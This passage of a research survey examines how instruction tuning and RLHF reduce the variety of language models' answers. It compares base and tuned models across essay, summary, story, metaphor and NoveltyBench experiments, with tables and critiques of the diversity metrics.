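H = − Σ p_j log2 p_j,   summed over the five most probable tokens
```

If all five tokens are equally probable, H is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. The average was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, equivalent to a choice among 2.8 (2^1.48) and 1.9 (2^0.96) equally likely tokens at each step. Over a 64-token continuation, this small difference per step compounds into a very large difference in the number of likely texts. The calculation leaves out tokens ranked below the fifth, which probably matter more for the base model, so the true gap may be larger.

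Mohammadi attributes the loss to RLHF, but Llama 2's chat model also went through SFT. The experiment compares the model only before and after all post-training, so it can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. It also covers only one size of one model family.

### Essays written with a base or a tuned model

People may still produce varied work with a model whose output lacks variety, because they can reject its suggestions. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this with 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as whether college athletes should be paid. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with help from OpenAI's base model GPT-3, and a third with help from InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback.

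In each session, a writer completed three essays, one under each condition, on different topics and in random order. When writing with a model, they could press the tab key to see five possible continuations of up to 30 tokens. They had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject all of them. Padmakumar and He sampled both models at a temperature of 0.9, with settings that discourage repetition, to avoid artificially reducing variety.

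They then had GPT-3.5 reduce each essay to a list of key points, about seven on average. They scored similarity with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also grouped similar key points across all essays in a condition and computed the share that were distinct. That share depends on how similar two points must be to count as one, and the table uses one of the four thresholds they tried.

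| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between essays on the same topic | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with InstructGPT were about 8% more similar to each other than essays written alone, and 5% more similar than those written with GPT-3. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference between essays written with GPT-3 and essays written alone was not.

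The GPT-3 essays matter because any kind of help could make essays more alike. Writers who accept suggestions from a common source might converge even if the source is very varied, and stopping to read five options could change how people write. If Padmakumar and He had compared only InstructGPT with writing alone, they could not have separated these effects from the effect of the tuned model. Writers with GPT-3 had the same interface and used it about as much. Writers accepted about 71% of suggestions from GPT-3 and 70% from InstructGPT, and the models contributed 36% and 32% of the text respectively. InstructGPT made the essays more similar even though it contributed slightly less of the text.

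The keystroke records support this explanation. Padmakumar and He used them to tell the writers' points from the model's, and only the model's points were more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3.

The last row of the table comes closest to testing per-prompt diversity directly, because it compares several continuations of the same text. InstructGPT's suggestions were nearly twice as similar to each other as GPT-3's. The effect on finished essays was much smaller, partly because people wrote most of the text. If a model writes a third of each essay, only about a ninth of the comparisons between passages in two essays are between two model-written passages.

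The results for individual topics are likely to be unstable, because there were only ten essays per topic in each condition. Padmakumar and He count six topics out of ten on which InstructGPT essays had significantly more similar key points than essays written alone, but the printed p-value for one of the six is 0.17, so five is the safer count. The similarity of key points also differed significantly between GPT-3 essays and essays written alone on five topics, though not overall.

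The main significance test also treats the essays' similarity scores as independent, although changing one essay changes the scores of the nine others on its topic. The test for distinct key points avoids this problem by reshuffling essays between conditions, and it also showed significantly less variety with InstructGPT. GPT-3 falls between the other two conditions on every similarity and distinctness measure in the table, so help of any kind may have a small effect that an experiment of this size could easily miss.

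GPT-3 and InstructGPT are not an exact before-and-after pair either. Padmakumar and He compared the base model davinci with the tuned model text-davinci-003, but OpenAI had built text-davinci-003 on a later base model. Some of the difference could therefore come from base training.

### Newer studies without a base model

Since 2025, researchers have measured the variety of models' ideas many times, but mostly in tuned models. The term "base model" can also mislead. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training models to be more diverse, and the "Base Model" column in its results refers to the models before this extra training. Those models were almost certainly already tuned, because the method aimed to restore variety lost in post-training and the prompts used system messages.

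Their scores still show how much an ordinary tuned model repeats itself. Deshpande and colleagues asked each model 100 times for a random persona with a first name, city of birth and occupation. They also collected 100 answers to the Divergent Association Task.

| Starting model | Different first names | Different cities | Different occupations | Distance between words in a list | Different words across all lists |
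|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 33 | 41 | 0.754 | 46% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33 | 31 | 52 | 0.748 | 61% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 41 | 35 | 19 | 0.723 | 34% |

No model was consistently the most varied. Llama produced almost twice as many different first names as the smaller OLMo model, but fewer occupations. The larger OLMo model produced only 19 different occupations in 100 attempts. The usual score on the Divergent Association Task doesn't measure variety across requests, as the last two columns show. Llama and the smaller OLMo model had nearly the same distance between words within a list, but Llama reused words much more from one list to the next.

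On the Alternate Uses Task, the starting models scored between 0.884 and 0.894. The score is the average distance between an object and the uses a model suggests for it, so it is a poor measure of whether the model keeps suggesting the same uses.

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) tests models on marketing tasks and measures how much their repeated answers to the same prompt differ. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied ideas, while xAI's Grok 3 and two Llama models tended to repeat ideas. Models with extra training in reasoning were not consistently more or less varied than the others. These differences can't be attributed to tuning because the comparison is between different companies' models.

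Azad and Baten compared more recent models with people. They took 50 separate answers per task from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human answers were uses for everyday objects, 659 slogans that 95 people wrote for a new smartphone, and 87 very short stories. The main score amounts to the mean pairwise cosine distance among a model's answers divided by the same measure for people's answers, so 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's.

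All nine combinations of model and task scored below 1. GPT-5.4's slogans scored 0.18, so two of its slogans were on average less than a fifth as far apart as two written by people. Claude's alternate uses scored 0.31.

The gap shrinks when answers count as repetitions only if they express the same use. On that measure, the scores for alternate uses were 0.72 for Claude, 0.87 for GPT-5.4 and 0.94 for Gemini. The formula is

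```
score = (1 − chance that two model answers match) / (1 − chance that two human answers match)
```

The denominator can't exceed 1, so Claude's score implies that two of its answers gave the same use at least 28% of the time. This is a lot of repetition, but less than the distance score suggests. Answers from one model probably also resemble each other in length and phrasing, which brings their embeddings closer together even when the ideas differ.

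Azad and Baten also prompted the models to adopt different personalities. Variety rose in eight of the nine combinations. The score for GPT-5.4's slogans rose from 0.18 to about 0.93, so the model could produce a much wider range than it did under a plain prompt. However, the personalities made no clear difference to its alternate uses.

### One list or many separate requests

A model can avoid repeating itself when it lists ten ideas in one reply, but not when it gets ten separate requests for one idea, because it has no access to its other replies. This is probably why the jokes in *Verbalized Sampling* were more varied when they came in one reply.

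Suppose a model's favourite idea has a probability of 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each. Ten separate requests produce on average

```
(1 − 0.5^10) + 5 × (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 4.3 distinct ideas
```

A model asked once for six ideas, with no repeats, gives six different ones. But if a thousand people each make that request, they all get the same six. A varied list helps the person who reads it, but when many people use the same model, it also matters whether their lists differ from one another.

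Mohammadi asked for customers one at a time because customers in a list are not independent. If the first is a retired teacher from Ohio, the model is less likely to invent another one. This helps with brainstorming, but a company that wants to simulate its market needs independent draws, since real customers do not avoid resembling each other. The gap between base and tuned models could well be smaller within a list than across separate requests, because avoiding repeats would restore some of the lost variety, but this does not appear to have been tested directly.

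Using a different prompt for each list can also increase variety across lists. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote lists of ten ideas for fitness products, each time as a different persona. A sample of 830 of its ideas fell into 27 categories, while the same number of human ideas fell into 28, though this is a fairly coarse measure of variety. Some of the variety in the model's ideas came from the personas that the researchers supplied, so the model might cover fewer categories if they repeated one plain prompt.

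Studies use the name Alternate Uses Task for different requests, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) asks models for one use of an object, while Deshpande and colleagues ask for exactly five.

### Three years of model releases

Patel and colleagues examined whether models from different providers have become more alike. They gave the Alternate Uses Task to 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered once for each of ten objects. They then grouped the models into nine periods by release date and measured the embedding distance between different providers' answers within each period.

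The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. Some providers have many more models than others, so Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The trend was downward in every repetition. On open-ended questions from real users, the distance fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

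The decline may partly reflect changes in how models present their answers. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding. If newer models write longer lists, or format them more similarly, the distance between embeddings could fall without the ideas becoming more alike. They suggest that future work check the effect of response length.

Even if the ideas have converged, the study can't show that tuning caused it, because it compares providers with each other and includes no base models. Similar post-training methods could have brought the models' answers closer together, but so could training on similar data or on each other's output. The study also can't show whether individual models have become more repetitive, because it has only one answer per object from each model.

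## Repeated answers to questions with many good answers

Many ordinary requests, such as summarising a post, naming a horse or recommending a car, have several good answers but don't call for much invention. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran an early test of how RLHF changes the variety of answers to such requests. Earlier studies had found a loss of variety in a few settings, but had measured it only by n-gram overlap.

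### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries, then applied RLHF to the result. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The researchers call per-prompt diversity "per-input" diversity, and they measured across-input diversity on one summary of each post.

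Two of the measures are EAD and embedding distance. The third uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A set of summaries scores higher when more of its sentences contradict each other and fewer imply each other.

The RLHF version of LLaMA had much lower per-input diversity than the SFT version on EAD and embedding distance, and slightly lower across-input diversity. The two versions did not differ meaningfully on the NLI score. Kirk and colleagues give exact figures for a similar experiment with OPT, another family of Meta models. The table shows the results for the largest OPT model they used, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

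| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI score | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about 0.06 (1/16), so the RLHF model must have written nearly the same summary of a post every time. But its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. In the four smaller OPT models, RLHF also cut the embedding distance between summaries of the same post by about 70%. The distance between summaries of different posts fell much less, by 0.02 to 0.10.

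The loss of variety is very large, but users need little variety in summaries. A good summary has to stick to the post, and some of the SFT model's variety probably came from errors. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF summaries beat the reference summaries more often than the SFT summaries did. The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it can't show whether SFT had already reduced the base model's variety.

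Kirk and colleagues also compared SFT and RLHF models on general instructions. They saw no meaningful difference in diversity in their initial experiments and did not pursue the comparison. They suspect that the diversity measures work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. Another possible reason is that the SFT model had learned from the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, itself a tuned model, so its own answers may already have had little variety before RLHF.

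Kirk and colleagues tried drift penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that stronger ones reduced per-input diversity and generally made the summaries worse. This conflicts with the theory that a stronger penalty preserves more variety. With a very strong penalty, the best solution in theory is the SFT model itself, so the training apparently did not reach that solution.

### One person's doubts and many people's differences

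Sixteen answers from one model can vary in two ways. One person asked several times to name a colour for "optimism" may waver between yellow and orange, while people in a group may each be certain of a different colour. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to separate variation within individuals from variation between them in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*.

In an earlier experiment with people, participants saw a word and picked the colour they most associated with it from 88 samples, then did so again in a second round. Murthy and colleagues asked language models for a colour code twice for each of 199 words, and repeated this for 150 simulated individuals. They scored each word as follows:

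```
d = average over individuals of  | within − between | / √2
```

Here "within" is the perceived difference between an individual's two colours, and "between" is the average difference between the colours of different individuals. If "within" is 10 and "between" is 30, the individual contributes (30 − 10)/√2, or 14.1. The average for people was 15.8.

The formula does not completely separate the two kinds of variation. Suppose every individual tosses a coin twice to choose between the same two colours, which are 40 apart. Half the individuals pick the same colour both times, a difference of 0, and half pick both colours, a difference of 40. The average difference between individuals is 20, so everyone again contributes 14.1, even though they all follow the same rule. A high score therefore doesn't prove that individuals differ, but a low score usually means that the answers hardly vary.

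Murthy and colleagues tried to simulate individuals by putting a different text before each question. Some texts described a persona by race, gender, home town, age and job. Others were the opening sentence of an unrelated Wikipedia article, either intact or with its words shuffled. They also tried raising the temperature with no added text. Both kinds of Wikipedia sentence increased variety more than the personas or the higher temperature did, so much of the gain may be noise.

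The second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. It covered ten common animals and ten American politicians, with 1,800 simulated individuals. For each concept, a statistical model grouped individuals who made similar choices, without fixing the number of groups in advance, and estimated the probability that there was more than one group. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The coin-toss problem affects this measure less, because random wavering seldom produces separate groups.

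### Which models the comparison covers

Murthy and colleagues attribute their result to alignment. They tested five pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, but dropped some because the models gave too many invalid answers.

| Without preference tuning | With preference tuning | Colours | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat | Starling | Both tested | Both tested |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | Both tested | Both tested |
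| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | Both tested | Both tested |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO | First dropped | Both tested |
| Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat | First dropped | First dropped |

Llama 2, the only base model, was dropped from both tasks, so each remaining comparison is between two tuned models, as in the summary experiment. These comparisons also isolate the effect of preference tuning less cleanly than the table suggests. Openchat had already been through a form of reinforcement learning. Each Zephyr model was trained from the same base as its partner, not from the partner itself, so the two may also differ in their SFT data.

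The preference-tuned models generally had similar or lower diversity. In the regressions, preference tuning lowered the colour score by an estimated 0.5 and the probability of more than one group by an estimated 0.08. Both effects are statistically significant, but 0.5 is small compared with the human score of 15.8. The Gemma pair was an exception in both tasks. In the colour task, its preference-tuned model was not less diverse when Murthy and colleagues varied the temperature.

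No model reached the human level of diversity on colours, and only a few models without preference tuning did so on similarity. People disagreed more about politicians than about animals, and the models did not reproduce this difference. But for at least one word, "skin", Openchat and Starling chose a wider range of skin tones than the human participants, who mostly picked light ones.

On the similarity questions, two simulated individuals agreed about as often as two people did, or less often. But the simulated individuals rarely formed distinct groups, which suggests that most of their disagreement was random. The embedding measures in other experiments can't separate random differences from systematic ones, because they count any difference between answers as variety.

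### Similar answers to real users' questions

The models in these two studies are small and old. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested much stronger ones on requests that people had sent to chatbots. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 WildChat questions with no single right answer. They put 100 of the questions to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered every question 50 times at a temperature of 1.

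In 79% of the combinations of model and question, the model's 50 answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a short description of a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

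Jiang and colleagues compare these similarities with those of randomly paired answers, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But random pairs mostly answer different questions, so their similarity would be low however inventive the models were. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the baseline should instead be answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief.

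They measured such pairs in the original answers of 43 of the models, grouping the answers by idea in two ways. The first clustered the answers' embeddings, and the second had a language model label each answer with its main idea. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Much of a score like 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar format.

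Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues report 61% for ordinary pairs, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times as high, but the ratio is rough because the 61% appears to be a share of questions, based on average similarity, rather than of pairs. Jiang and colleagues have since made their wording more cautious, and now say that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

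### Most metaphors for time are rivers

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers of 25 models form two clusters on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They used one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, to identify what each of the 750 answers compared time to.

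| Time compared to | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% |
| A pickpocket | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 13.6% |
| A fire | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers from the original 43 models, and weaving in only 3.3%. The repetition is therefore still extreme, but it consists of one dominant metaphor alongside many rare ones, and the second cluster is much less important than it appears on the map.

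Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other subjects, including love, food and the internet, and answers about time were among the least varied on most measures. Across all twelve subjects, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, so newer models were about as repetitive as those in the original study.

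Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose, lowered the share of the most common idea to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the labelling model left many more of the answers unclassified.

Nobody knows how many people would also choose the river, which has been a common metaphor for time since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but dropped it because they suspected language models had written most of the responses.

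Neither study compares a model before and after tuning. Jiang and colleagues list base training, preference tuning, memorisation and contamination with other models' output as possible causes, but do not establish which are responsible. Other researchers have since tested models from each stage of training on Infinity-Chat questions, and found that base models can also converge on similar answers when the prompt makes them answer like assistants.

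### Grouping the answers to one request

Labelling ideas works for metaphors, but it needs a rule for when two answers are the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different.

Their benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 and took 1,000 from WildChat. A model answers each prompt ten times, and the main score is the number of different answers. The table shows some of GPT-4o's answers to three prompts and the answers eight people gave.

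| Request | Five answers from GPT-4o | Answers from eight people |
|---|---|---|
| A name for a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains | Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist, Luna Cascade, Luna Mist | Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte, Greg |
| A winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize | Maryam Mirzakhani four times, Terence Tao once | Seven different mathematicians |
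| The best car to get in 2023 | Toyota RAV4 Hybrid five times | Eight different cars |

The names for the filly show how the grouping works. "Silver Mist" starts the first group. The two answers with "Silvermist" join it because they suggest the same name with a different spelling, although the surrounding sentences differ. "Luna Cascade" starts a second group. "Luna Mist" is harder to place because it shares a word with each group. Under the rule it probably starts a third, since someone who disliked the other names might still like it. By this count, GPT-4o gave three different answers out of five, all with the same moonlit or silvery theme, and the people gave eight out of eight.

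NoveltyBench automates these decisions with a classifier trained on 1,000 pairs of answers that the researchers labelled by hand. The program compares each new answer with a random answer from each existing group and puts it in the first group that matches. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.

The result can therefore depend on chance. Suppose the classifier matches "Luna Mist" with both "Silver Mist" and "Luna Cascade", but doesn't match those two with each other. If "Luna Mist" comes last, there are two groups. If it comes first, "Silver Mist" joins it, and "Luna Cascade" then joins them or starts a new group, depending on which of the two the program compares it with. The classifier also makes many mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues give its accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in the main text but 71% in the appendix. Averaging over 1,100 prompts removes most of the chance variation,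 but not any consistent tendency to merge or split answers.

### Distinct answers from twenty models

The second NoveltyBench score, utility, also takes quality into account. It assumes that a user who has read an answer asks for another with probability p:

```
utility = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) ] × Σ p^(i−1) × new(i) × quality(i),   with p = 0.8 and k = 10
```

Here new(i) is 1 if answer i differs from all earlier answers and 0 if it repeats one, and a reward model rates each answer's quality from 1 to 10. Ten different answers of quality 8 score 8, while a single answer of that quality repeated ten times scores 1.8.

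| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Larger models mostly gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones from the same family. Some of the small models' variety was of little use. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of distinct answers of all 20 models but had a lower utility than GPT-4o. Gemma 2 2B's variety was useful, since it had the highest utility of all. Le Bronnec and colleagues had found that larger models covered more of the range of human texts, but the researchers pooled answers to different prompts.

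Llama 3.1 8B gave many more distinct answers than the similarly sized Gemma 2 9B. It also lost the least diversity of the models in the story experiment by Peeperkorn and colleagues. NoveltyBench includes no base models, so its results can't show whether Llama's higher score comes from milder tuning or a more varied base model.

### What the human comparison measures

The eight people in the comparison co-wrote the study, and they answered only the 100 prompts that the researchers had written. Zhang and colleagues expect this group to be less varied than people in general, because all eight work or study at one university. But the group knew what the benchmark was for, which may have encouraged unusual answers like "Oolong" and "Greg".

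A group of people gave more varied answers than Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro did in eight separate attempts. Rephrasing the prompt, or telling the model to give every user a novel answer, helped only slightly. When the models could see their earlier answers and had to give different ones, all three roughly matched the people. So these models could produce the alternatives, but rarely did when each request was separate.

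The comparison is between one model and eight people, so it mixes the two kinds of variation that Murthy and colleagues tried to separate. Someone who thinks the Honda Civic is the best car will probably say so every time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a model should behave like one consistent adviser or like a varied group. Consistency is arguably a virtue in recommending a car, although it means a million users get the same recommendation. There is less reason to suggest the same name to everyone who owns a gray filly.

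### Scores since 2025

Few newer models have been scored. In *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 3.09 different answers out of ten for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. This is in the same range as the 2025 results. They also asked four models 15 open-ended questions, and most pairs of answers from the same model again had a similarity between 0.8 and 1.

Their own method searches the web for random nouns and gives the model different results as background material for each answer. It raised Qwen's score to 4.48 and GPT-4o mini's from 2.65 to 3.41. A version of Llama 3.1 that its developers had trained specifically for diversity scored 7.35 without this method, so post-training doesn't have to produce a repetitive model.

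An independent rerun in December 2025 by Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for language models, measured 2.62 different answers for GPT-4o mini, almost the same as the original 2.65. This agrees with the paper rather than the NoveltyBench website, which lists every model exactly one answer higher.

Comparable scores are hard to find for the leading models of 2026. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) collects results from several creativity benchmarks but has none for GPT-5.4 on NoveltyBench or Infinity-Chat. The metaphors Schaeffer and colleagues collected are better evidence that newer models still repeat themselves, but they cover only one kind of request.

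## Fifteen tasks on one model family, from base to final version

Most of the evidence on recent models lacks a base model for comparison. Karouzos and colleagues included one and tested a much wider range of requests than the story experiments did. They gave 15 tasks to the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 and to 12 models made from it, and collected 16 answers per prompt.

### Three lines of training

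| Line | Models tested | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Think | 3 | SFT on about 2.3 million answers with written reasoning, then DPO, then RLVR |
| Instruct | 3 | SFT on about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, then DPO, then RLVR |
| RL-Zero | 6 | Reinforcement learning applied straight to the base model |

Karouzos and colleagues tested the Think and Instruct checkpoints after each training stage. The answers in the Think SFT data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct data came from more sources, including several versions of OpenAI's GPT. The RL-Zero models differ mainly in whether training rewarded performance on mathematics, code, instruction following, or general requests.

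The first two lines overlap because the Instruct line starts from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which describes Olmo 3's training, reports that starting there improved the Instruct model's mathematics and code without making its answers longer.

The tasks cover summaries, code, mathematics and factual questions, general instructions, stories, and requests that test whether tuning imposes a single perspective. Most tasks have 500 prompts. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers removed that reasoning before measuring diversity.

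Averaged over the 15 tasks, the mean embedding distance between answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Since the score can't go below 1, that is about two thirds of the largest possible drop. On average, Think kept 38% of the base model's embedding distance, Instruct 34% and RL-Zero 93%.

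### Better stories, but fewer kinds

The story prompts come from the same Reddit dataset that Peeperkorn and colleagues used. The last column of the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model's story beat a base-model story.

| Model | Embedding distance | Vendi Score | Lexical diversity (EAD) | Wins against base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.54 | 6.9 | 0.23 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 0.24 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 96.8 |
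| Think, final | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 97.3 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.28 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 93.1 |
| Instruct, final | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 97.3 |
| RL-Zero, range of six models | 0.52–0.55 | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 | 49–55 |

A Vendi Score of 2.6 does not necessarily mean that the 16 stories fall into two or three groups. Sixteen stories that all have a similarity of 0.8 to each other would score 2.7, so the final models' scores are about what their average distance of 0.20 would produce without any groups. The two measures are also not independent evidence, because they use the same embeddings.

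The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and the researchers swapped the order of the stories to cancel any preference for the first or second. A win rate of 97% is too high to dismiss as a quirk of the judge, but it doesn't measure diversity. The judge compares one story with another, so a model that wrote the same good story 16 times could win every comparison. The judge is also a tuned model and may prefer the kind of prose that tuned models write. Karouzos and colleagues treat its verdicts as supplementary for this kind of reason.

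RL-Zero kept practically all of the base model's variety in stories, but its stories were no better, so it is not an example of a model that learned to write well without losing variety. Its training did not reward good fiction, which probably explains both results. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave a model's variety intact on a task it does not reward.

General instructions were an exception to RL-Zero's high average. On this task, the model with general rewards won 77% of comparisons with the base model, but its embedding distance fell by half, from 0.32 to 0.16. The distance fell nearly as much for the model rewarded for following instructions, which won only 33%, so better answers alone don't explain the loss. The Vendi Score hardly changed for either model (2.2 at base and 2.0 after training), which makes the size of the loss uncertain.

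### More varied words, more similar content

In the story table, lexical diversity moved in the opposite direction from semantic diversity. In the Think line, EAD, a lexical measure, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance, a semantic measure, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models express the same content in varied vocabulary and phrasing.

This is possible because the two measures respond to different kinds of repetition. EAD pools the words of all 16 answers, so it falls when one answer repeats itself, even if the answers have nothing in common. Embedding distance only compares whole answers with each other. Two small sets of stories illustrate the difference, using the simple share of distinct words in place of EAD.

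```
Set A:  "The ship sank. The ship sank. The ship sank."
        "The dog ran. The dog ran. The dog ran."
        5 distinct words out of 18 = 0.28, two different events

Set B:  "The old keeper lit the lamp at dusk."
        "At nightfall an elderly man kindled his light."
        14 distinct words out of 16 = 0.88, one event
```

A model that went from writing set A to writing set B would gain lexical diversity and lose semantic diversity.

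Some of the measured rise may have occurred because the base model gets stuck repeating phrases and the tuned model doesn't. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this, but their results fit it. The base model's four lowest EAD scores were on the four tasks with the longest average answers, and a model has more chance to repeat itself in a long answer. Length alone may also have lowered these scores, since EAD corrects for it imperfectly. In both supervised lines, EAD rose on ten of the 15 tasks but fell on one set of news summaries, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems.

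Other experiments suggest that lexical diversity also falls when measured by comparing the wording of different answers. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) had base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 explain their answers to multiple-choice questions, five times per question. After tuning, the explanations overlapped more with each other in all nine combinations of model and test. The share of distinct word pairs rose in three and fell in six.

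Proskurina and colleagues then looked only at questions on which the base and tuned versions chose the same answer, and cut the explanations to equal length. For one test, the share of distinct word pairs in this subset rose by about 0.05 for Mistral and Llama, but the explanations still overlapped more with each other. Peeperkorn and colleagues' n-gram score also compares stories with one another, which may be why it fell along with their semantic scores.

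Long answers and a low temperature may also matter. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled answers of at most 100 tokens from each stage of OLMo 2 7B at a temperature of 1.0. They cut the answers to each prompt to equal length and scored how unpredictable each one was to a separate base model given the others as context, with a discount for incoherent text. On 150 general instructions, the average score fell from 0.48 at base to 0.33 after SFT, 0.29 after DPO and 0.28 after RLVR.

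In that experiment, EAD agreed with both this score and embedding distance. Short answers give a base model little room to repeat itself, and OLMo 2 is also a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But the rise in EAD is weak evidence that tuned models have more ways to tell a story.

### Contested topics

On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, embedding distance fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in both final models. Both kept 22% of the base model's variety, compared with 37% for stories. This was close to the lowest share in the study, though one set of news summaries kept slightly less, at 20% for Think and 18% for Instruct.

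Similar embeddings don't have to mean identical opinions. "The state should ban this" and "The state should not ban this" share a topic and nearly all their words. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a version of the NLI score that Kirk and colleagues had applied to summaries:

```
logical diversity = 1 − average of [ P(implies) − P(contradicts) ],  over pairs of answers
```

The score is 0 if the answers all imply each other and 1 if they are unrelated or if implications and contradictions balance. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95.

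Think's answers to the same question could therefore contradict each other even though their embeddings had become very similar. But a score of 1.04 means only that the average probability of a contradiction was 0.04 higher than that of an implication. The method also compares sentences by position, such as the third sentence of one answer with the third of another, so it can miss agreement between answers that make their points in a different order. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining contradictions are different points of view or incoherence. To find out whether any viewpoint disappeared, researchers would need to study which positions the answers take.

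The same score stayed above 1 for stories in both final models, at 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct. This is weak evidence that the plots differ, because a story whose keeper is called Elias contradicts one whose keeper is called Mara, even if everything else is the same.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

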